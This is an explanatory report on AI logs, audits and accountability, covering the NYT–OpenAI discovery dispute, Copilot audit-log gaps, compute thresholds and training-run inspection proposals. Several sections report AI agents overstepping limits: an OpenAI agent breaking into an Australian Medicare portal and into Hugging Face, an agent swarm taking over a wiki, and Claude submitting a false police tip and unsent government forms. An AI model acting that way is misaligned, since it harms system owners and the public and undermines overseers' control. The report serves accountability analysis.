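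### What 20 million chats can show

A random sample is a good way to measure how common something is. Suppose ChatGPT reproduced one of the plaintiffs' articles in one chat out of every 100,000. A sample of 20 million chats would contain about 200 examples, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 14 per cent. A sample of 120 million would contain about 1,200 examples and reduce the margin to about 6 per cent. Either estimate would be precise enough for a court deciding whether copying was rare or common.

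A sample is much worse for finding a particular article. If ChatGPT reproduced the article in a fraction $r$ of all chats, the chance that a sample of $n$ chats contains at least one example is about

$$1 - e^{-nr}$$

An article that turned up once in every 100 million chats would have an 18 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 20 million chats and a 70 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 120 million. The sample size could affect how much money the plaintiffs can claim, because US copyright law allows damages for each work infringed. The publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The sample of 20 million has fewer than two chats per work.

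De-identification can also damage the evidence. News stories are full of names, so a program that removes names from a chat will also remove them from any article the chat contains, and a search for matching passages may then miss the article. According to Сизов, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with so many redactions that the court called it unusable.

Even a perfectly redacted chat wouldn't show whether the person who wrote it used to subscribe to the Times. The sample also left out API customers, so it can't show what ChatGPT's underlying models produced in other companies' products.

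### Searches that OpenAI had already run

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block answers that repeated protected books and articles. Later logs show only what got past the filter, so the earlier ones are better evidence of how the model behaved without it.

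In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they mainly accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for the plaintiffs' work.

The second accusation draws on an OpenAI engineer's April testimony. In the plaintiffs' account, as Сизов reports it, the engineer revealed that OpenAI had already searched its training data for copyrighted journalism. Before the Times sued, OpenAI had also collected about 78 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which it used to study how far its answers infringed copyright. Meanwhile, OpenAI was telling the court that it couldn't search its training data and that retrieving and anonymising chats would be a heavy technical burden.

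If the plaintiffs have described the testimony fairly, OpenAI's argument about burden looks weak, since it already had nearly four times as many anonymised chats as it later agreed to hand over. There may be an innocent explanation, since data anonymous enough for a company's own researchers may not be anonymous enough for its opponents in court, and preparing it could take real work. But OpenAI could have told the plaintiffs in 2024 that the collection existed and let a judge decide whether it was suitable.

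The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI deleted billions of outputs after they sued, and that it replaced millions of the logs in the sample they requested. Replacing logs could bias a random sample even if every substitute was a genuine chat, because whoever picks the substitutes can leave out damaging ones. OpenAI could easily have made any later change detectable by giving the plaintiffs a hash of the sample on the day it was drawn.

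These are one side's accusations. In March Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, and the court appears not to have ruled on the July request. OpenAI points out that the court dismissed some of the Times's claims in August. Rijo reports that by 2 November the publishers were waiting for the court to rule on summary judgment, which would decide all or part of the case without a trial.

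### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November at a senator's request.

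OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company waited 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for a day and a half. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

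Nearly everything in the email about the agent's behaviour came from OpenAI's records. According to the email, the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of program files and settings, and obtained a list of files. It had also created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

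By 15 September, Services Australia's security staff had confirmed, with help from penetration testers, that the weakness existed. This made OpenAI's account more believable, but it showed only that somebody could have got in. To learn what the agent did in June, the agency needed either OpenAI's logs or its own server's records from that morning. If the test file or some trace of it had survived, the agency could have confirmed part of the account from its own system.

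The statement about patients' records deserves more caution than the rest. OpenAI's admission of the break-in is credible because it had no reason to invent something that embarrassed it in front of a national government. But it did have a reason to play down the damage, and its finding of "no evidence" depends on how complete the logs were and how thoroughly they were searched. That qualification was lost as the story spread. Smalley and Greig (2026) state flatly in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents didn't access individuals' medical records. They may well be right, but OpenAI didn't go quite so far in its email.

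OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed reporting the breach because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it should have reported the breach much sooner. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered it if OpenAI hadn't written.

OpenAI's logs are also expensive to search. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that, the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was using AI models and about 7,000 dedicated chips to search 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If OpenAI had handed the Australian government everything, the government would have needed a similar operation to make sense of it, and probably another company's AI to avoid relying on OpenAI's. It could check a single run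 much more cheaply, but only if it knew the run's date.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* observes that AI developers have "the greatest visibility" of how their models behave, and finds that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting with a deadline, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty.

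### When the victim noticed first

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, did better than Services Australia at spotting an intruder. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had already fixed the problem. It could describe the intrusion but had to guess what kind of software was behind it. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the agent was its own, according to ORX News' *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing*. Hugging Face's records showed what had happened to its servers, but finding out whose agent it was and what it had been told to do required OpenAI's records.

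The discovery may have helped Australia too. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) begins its account of how the company learned of the Medicare breach with the Hugging Face incident. If that incident prompted OpenAI to review its old runs, Services Australia learned of the breach partly because another organisation had been watching its own servers.

Outsiders can also learn about an incident from a developer's staff. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the employees' allegation was about executives.

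### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on actions that Claude had taken on real websites without anyone intending it to. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case from 18 July, in which Anthropic had given a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

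The police had received the tip in July and marked it as spam. They could not have known that it came from an AI company's test until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). That was 81 days after the event, about as long as Services Australia waited. The police called the delay unacceptable.

This is the best documented of the incidents in one respect, because two organisations with different interests each had a record of the same message. The police could compare Anthropic's description of the tip with the copy in their files, and could have caught any softening of the wording.

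The report also described a case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. Anderson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic didn't name the site. Anthropic may have a good reason for that, but without the name, journalists and researchers can't ask the agency what it received.

They also can't check a developer's statement that it found nothing. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company knew of no unauthorised dealings between Claude and Australian government systems. "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked," he said. To test this, an agency would have to search its own servers for visits from Claude, possibly without knowing what to look for.

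Publishing a log is more helpful than describing it, because outsiders can read it and disagree with the developer about what the model was doing. After some earlier incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during security exercises, Anthropic released the full transcript of one incident so that others could build on its analysis. But Anthropic chose which transcript to release, so readers can learn little from it about how typical the behaviour was. The company also reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. If an agent could edit the log of its own work, even an honest developer might unknowingly hand over a false one.

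### Gaps in Microsoft's audit logs

Even customers who hold the log themselves sometimes can't rely on it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's files, and Microsoft's software gives the customer an audit log showing who used which file. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Copilot could use a file without the log properly recording it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes the log entry as missing altogether. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) is more specific, saying that the entry existed but lacked the file's name.

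Microsoft fixed the fault on 17 August but reportedly decided not to notify customers. A company that had relied on its log to conclude that a departing employee hadn't read certain files might therefore not have known that it had good reason to check again.

Datadog Security Labs found a related problem in Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. Some changes administrators made to an agent's settings produced no log entries, although Microsoft had stated in its documentation that they would.

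A person who asks for a log and doesn't get the information may be facing any of four problems, and they call for different remedies:

| Problem | Example | How an outsider might detect it | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company withholds the log | The 20 million chats before January 2026 | The company admits that it has the log | A court order |
| The company deleted it | The outputs that the Times says OpenAI erased | Testimony, gaps in the dates, or a surviving copy | An early order to preserve it |
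| The log leaves something out | Copilot entries without a file name | Opening a test file and reading the entry | A fix, and a warning to customers |
| Nobody recorded the event | Settings changes in Copilot Studio | Making a change and looking for the entry | Another party's record |

If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent in a lawsuit, an American judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company. A company that never made the records usually faces no such penalty unless a rule required it to keep them. This gives a cautious company a reason to log less. Many users would welcome that, since a company can't hand over chats it hasn't kept to a newspaper that sues it.

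### Whose privacy a log contains

Privacy gave a landlord little reason to refuse when a cropper asked to see his account. The account covered the cropper's own cotton and his family's groceries, and the landlord could have copied out that page without showing him anyone else's. The landlord might have preferred to keep the cotton's sale price private, but half of that cotton was the cropper's share.

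ChatGPT's logs include users' questions about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and often mention friends and relatives who never agreed to appear there. None of these people are parties to the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. The company argues for their privacy in court, but it would also like to keep damaging evidence from the plaintiffs. A judge still can't simply dismiss the privacy argument as an excuse, because the users' interest is real whatever OpenAI's motives are.

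A court could protect users better than this one did, without leaving the search to OpenAI. It could appoint a neutral expert to run the plaintiffs' searches on OpenAI's premises and release only the matches, plus a random sample of the other chats to show what the searches missed. The plaintiffs would receive far fewer private conversations, though the process would be slower and the two sides would probably fight over the search terms.

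Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding other kinds of log. Users can see their own chats without exposing another customer, and the token counts behind a bill reveal very little about anyone. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was working on an internal test that included no customer's conversation. A developer might reasonably refuse to publish such a log while the weakness remains, since it amounts to instructions for breaking in and may also contain the data the agent took. Neither reason justifies withholding it from the server's owner.

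Services Australia therefore had a stronger claim to the log of one morning in June than the Times had to millions of strangers' conversations. But the Times had a court order, while OpenAI had only offered to brief the agency's staff and provide "supporting evidence". A criminal investigation might have given Australia more power to demand the original log, but in October the government was still considering whether the break-in had violated any Australian law.

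## Records of the computing power used to train models

Australian officials wanted OpenAI's logs to learn what an agent had done to one server. Regulators also need developers' records to determine whether a law applies to a model. Several AI laws apply only to models trained with at least a set amount of compute, and usually only the developer can calculate the total. A developer near a threshold can avoid some legal duties by understating its compute, whereas a provider billing by the token earns more by overstating a customer's usage.

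### Where the laws draw the line

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose once its training compute passes $10^{23}$ FLOP. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider has to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, so a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP is not necessarily exempt (European Commission, 2025).

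California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use $10^{26}$, ten times the higher European figure.

Lawmakers chose compute partly because a developer can estimate it before there is a finished model to test. In Europe a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the $10^{25}$ threshold or expecting to reach it. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notice must include the provider's estimate and method. The Commission can then ask for more information and evaluate the model itself. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and full enforcement powers begin in August 2026.

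Compute has become a less reliable sign of what a model can do. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, many of them far less. These included models that had set new records for ability. 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

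McCandlish's figure comes from records that only Anthropic holds. It makes the company look efficient, but it also supports a rule that would cover more of the company's models. A developer trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to argue for such a rule.

### The arithmetic of a training run

For most language models, a good estimate of the compute in the main training run is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

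where $N$ is the number of parameters, or weights, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from counting operations. Each token passes through the model once, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, so the total is $2 + 4 = 6$.

Meta has published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

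$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a bit over a third of the Californian one.

The other method estimates training compute from the chips' speed and hours of use. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second at full speed. If the chips had never waited for data or for each other, those hours would have supplied $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Meta put its real utilisation at 38 to 43 per cent, which gives between $4.2 \times 10^{25}$ and $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

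The chip method gives an estimate 10 to 25 per cent higher than the token method. Restarts after hardware faults could explain the gap, as could other work that Meta included in the hours. Both estimates still rely on Meta's figures, but a false figure in one would probably make it disagree with the other.

Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these $N$ in the formula is the number used per token. An outsider who knows only such a model's total parameter count could overestimate its training compute by a factor of ten or more.

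### What belongs in the total

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the approaches that succeed. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic training data for the new one. Some training runs fail, and developers discard the results.

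Suppose a developer's figures look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Activity | Compute, in units of $10^{25}$ FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Writing synthetic data | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| An abandoned run | 2.0 | 12.5 |

SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition doesn't mention synthetic data. On that reading the total is $9.5 \times 10^{25}$, just under California's line. The European guidelines do include synthetic data, according to PPC Land's account of the thresholds, and by their method the same model would come to $10.5 \times 10^{25}$. (It would be far above Europe's own threshold either way.)

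The same doubt applies to McCandlish's statement. He was describing single training runs, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says that huge amounts of compute still go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A model whose main run used $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could be over or under $10^{26}$, depending on how much of that other work counts toward its total.

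Even if a rule clearly includes synthetic data, it is still unclear whether text that the developer generated and then discarded counts. Generating a token takes about $2N$ operations, where $N$ is the model's number of parameters, which is less than training on one because the model doesn't have to learn from it. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best trillion, this takes $8.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a fifth of the computation used in Llama's own pretraining. Counting only the text that the developer kept would reduce that to about a fiftieth of pretraining.

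PPC Land describes the European test as covering computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. An abandoned run would probably fall outside it, because none of its updates end up in a finished model. But a developer that gives up on a run in its third month may restart from a copy saved in the second, and the finished model would then include the updates made before that copy was saved. To check which part of the run the developer had counted, an inspector would need the run's history as well as the total.

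These rules are still open to argument. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Who else has a record

Several other businesses see part of a large training run:

| Who | What they can record | What they usually can't see |
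|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The chips a customer rented, and for how long | Which program ran on them, and how efficiently |
| Chip seller | How many chips the buyer received | What the buyer did with them |
| Electricity supplier | The power a site drew each hour | How the site divided it between jobs |
| Satellite observer | Buildings, cooling equipment and construction | Anything indoors |

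The cloud company has the best of these records. It charges the customer for chip time, so an error in either direction would give one of them a reason to complain. Gin tickets were similarly useful in a sharecropper's case because the cotton buyer and the landlord both cared about the weight.

A cloud company's record can rule out a large training run more easily than it can prove one. If a customer's rented chips couldn't have reached $10^{26}$ FLOP even at full speed for every hour, the customer didn't reach it on those chips. But the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta reported could in principle have supplied slightly more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the real figure was less than half of that. To make a closer estimate, the cloud company would need to know how close to full speed the chips ran and how much of the time was spent on experiments or on answering users' requests.

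Cloud companies aren't neutral, either. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. They might be reluctant to report something that would hurt a company they partly own.

When a developer uses its own data centres, no cloud company has a separate record that could contradict the developer's. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own machines, so it also kept the record of the chip hours. Nvidia would know how many chips it had sold Meta, and the utility would know how much electricity it had supplied, but neither could match its figures to one model. Google also designs its own AI chips, so there is no independent chip seller with a sales record, though the factory that makes the chips knows how many it shipped.

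### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates training compute for models whose developers don't publish it. It uses the token formula where it can find the size of the model and its training data, and the chip formula where it can find the hardware and the length of the run. If a developer has released neither pair of figures, Epoch may have to infer the compute from the model's test scores or the developer's known spending.

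Epoch grades its estimates by confidence. The best grade allows for an error of about a factor of three in either direction, and the weaker grades allow for factors of about ten and thirty. An estimate of $5 \times 10^{25}$ in the best grade therefore means somewhere between $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{26}$. A regulator could be fairly sure that such a model was over the European threshold, but could not tell which side of California's it was on.

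For data centres, Epoch combines satellite pictures with building permits and company announcements. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building gives a rough idea of how much power the site can use. Estimates from cooling alone can be wrong by about a factor of two, because the same fans can run at different speeds.

A data centre's capacity is a poor guide to the computing power used to train any one model. For example, a 300-megawatt site that needs 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, would hold 200,000 chips. At the H100's speed and 40 per cent utilisation, it could supply about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days. If the developer used a tenth of the chips to train one model and the rest for customers and experiments, the training run would use about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is below California's threshold.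 A run on a fifth of the chips would exceed the threshold, but the site would look the same in satellite images.

### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of training record, the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use this measure when setting shared safety limits. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

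Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $n$ tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40 per cent would have a loss of 0.92. The figures that 机器之心 reproduces include 0.904 for GPT-4o (2024) and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026). If OpenAI used this formula without adjustment, the typical probability of a correct token rose from about 40 to 47 per cent.

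Two days later the evaluation organisation METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. OpenAI had given figures for only 13 models, so the steeper part can rest on at most a handful. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

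Anyone can repeat METR's calculation using only the numbers that OpenAI published, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check those numbers. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and running the test also requires the base models, which the company keeps private. OpenAI also chose the text, took the measurements and decided which models to include. Similarly, a sharecropper who could do arithmetic could confirm the sum in a landlord's account without knowing the price of the cotton.

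Critics saw reasons for caution even if OpenAI measured honestly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If GPT-4o uses fewer tokens than GPT-4 for the same code, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. That would hide some early progress and exaggerate the later speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might result from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted having little unseen text to test on.

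The bend may also be real but have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining and then benefited from two years of research all at once. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, as he thinks OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. If so, METR's ratio compares a recovery with a slump. METR's two slopes average about 0.047 a year over the four years from late 2022, and the recent rate is 3.3 times that, which is still fast.

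Anthropic's figures offer a partial comparison. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released his company's loss curve in reply. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, points out, so only the shapes can be compared. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026, but the numbers it lists show a much gentler change than OpenAI's:

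| Anthropic's models | Fall in loss | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2026 | 0.313 to 0.250 | 0.020 |
| April to November 2026, without internal models | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.022 |
| April to November 2026, with the best internal model | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

A steep drop just before April wouldn't be visible within the first row, so this doesn't rule out an acceleration at Anthropic. But it suggests that the sevenfold figure partly reflects OpenAI's history.

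None of this shows how much compute either company used. Loss can fall because of a longer run, better data or a better method, and the curves don't distinguish between these causes. Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after that run. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's combined index of abilities, and o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, scores 149. But GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped it first even though it is the weaker model.

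OpenAI had little obvious reason to falsify its figures in November, when nothing depended on them. That would change if governments or developers adopted a limit. Kaplan points out that a developer could then make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. But making the finished product look weaker would reduce sales.

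An outside evaluator with access to the company can learn more than METR did from OpenAI's published table, but the developer may still control what reaches the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing evidence, which is much better than silent editing, but readers have to trust its judgement of material they can't see. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the missing evidence included Anthropic's loss figures. If he was right, then after a competitor had published first, Anthropic published in December what it had considered too sensitive a month earlier.

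### Proposals for inspecting training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme for checking training runs against evidence that the chips themselves record. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) It has four main steps:

1. Built-in software on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the weights from along the way.
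3. Governments track AI chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer supplies the matching transcript, and the two sides check that training in the way it describes would have produced those weights.

A small random sample of chips can be enough to detect a forbidden run. If an owner used 5 per cent of its chips for the run, and each of those chips kept a snapshot, the chance that a sample of $n$ chips includes none of them is $0.95^n$. That chance falls below 5 per cent at 59 chips, whether the owner has ten thousand or a million.

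Checking a developer's training transcript against a snapshot of the weights on the chip is closer to a checkweigher's work than audits of hidden tokens are, because the snapshot is taken during training and the transcript provided later has to match it. A developer could invent a transcript, but it would have to produce those weights. Once inspectors accept the transcript, they can use it to work out the total compute, the kind of data, or how much of the training was reinforcement learning.

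Shavit acknowledged that nobody had a proven way to stop a determined developer from constructing a false transcript that passes inspection, and he treated this as a research problem. It is also difficult to repeat a training run exactly, because the same training can give slightly different numbers the second time. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest developer can try to exploit.

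Older chips are another difficulty, because by 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all. The scheme can reliably detect only runs too large to train on these untracked chips. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, while $10^{25}$ needs only about 3,200. The lower threshold that Anthropic wants would therefore cover more of the important models, but runs near it would be easier to hide.

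The growth of reinforcement learning and synthetic data also makes inspection harder, because in both, chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers. A snapshot from such a chip would show an ordinary finished model, so inspectors would have to find out where the text went.

Developers will probably object mainly on grounds of secrecy, since a transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Anthropic withheld material from METR's readers that was presumably much less valuable than a full set of weights. Shavit proposes giving inspectors hashes of the transcripts and doing the checking jointly, in a way that reveals only whether the run followed the rules. That requires a computer that both sides trust, which is hard to arrange between a company and its own government and much harder between rival countries.

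Reporting by cloud companies would be easier to start, because they already keep billing records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and report them to governments. The companies would need to see only how many chips a customer used and for how long, not its data or code. A customer could still divide a training run between several cloud companies, so somebody would have to combine their reports. The proposal also wouldn't cover a developer that trains models in its own data centers.

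In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for checks that wouldn't all fail at once. Besides security features inside the chips, they considered separate monitoring devices attached to them, which a suspicious government might trust more than the chip maker's own design. They also included measures that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who worked on a secret training run doesn't need access to the weights to know that it took place. Much of the equipment they describe doesn't yet exist or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it.

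## Laws that require independent audits of AI developers

Illinois has passed a law that will give outside auditors access to AI developers' internal records, while schemes for inspecting training runs are still proposals. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028 the largest developers will need an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. The audits cover how a developer manages catastrophic risks, not customers' bills, so they won't help a company that doubts its token count.

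### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

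The auditor must determine whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks. That section also covers the reports that developers publish with new models, and it bans materially false statements about risk. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor will check that a developer follows its own procedure for handling incidents but doesn't have to check that the developer told the state about each one.

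Developers set many of the standards by defining the thresholds in their own frameworks, so a company that promises little can easily keep its promises. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about trivial safety claims in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and want auditors to also measure companies against outside standards.

### Who hires the auditor, and what the auditor can read

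In Illinois the developer will choose and pay the auditor, whereas British miners chose and paid their own checkweigher. Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of such models, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The audit provisions don't specifically mention server logs or compute records. An auditor who wanted the original log of an internal test would have to argue that it was reasonably necessary, and the Act doesn't say who would settle a disagreement. The developer can also require the auditor to read the materials at the developer's premises, and can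 restrict note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act gives these officials no explicit right to the full version, even if they ask for it. (It does exempt full versions in their possession from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some.)

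Redactions must protect something specific, such as trade secrets or public safety, and the developer must explain them as far as it safely can. An auditor sees the full text of the developer's other publications, so it can check whether their redactions follow this rule. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, so those redactions may go unchecked by anyone outside the company until the next year's audit.

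### Refusals and false records

A developer that fails to get the audit, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York's law also bars private lawsuits over violations, while California's lets certain employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

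The Act has no separate penalty for refusing to show the auditor a particular record. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary access doesn't satisfy the law. The auditor's own remedy is to note the refusal in the report, which must describe the information the auditor reviewed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

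The law also covers false records less clearly than false statements. An employee who alters an internal log hasn't necessarily made a statement about risk or compliance, though a developer that relied on the altered log in a public report might have made one. In 1887, by contrast, Parliament made tampering with a colliery's scale an offence in itself.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer that the audit rule covers, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost at least that much. A developer could in theory save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, but the damage to its reputation would probably outweigh the savings, especially if it had supported the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules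 Coming to Illinois*.

Anthropic also influenced the audit rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and protecting company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. Companies facing audits therefore helped to write the rules on what auditors can take away. That doesn't make the amendments bad, since a developer knows better than most which documents would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

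### Laws that stop at disclosure

California and New York also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither state requires an independent audit of whether developers follow their frameworks.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Independent audit |
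|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |

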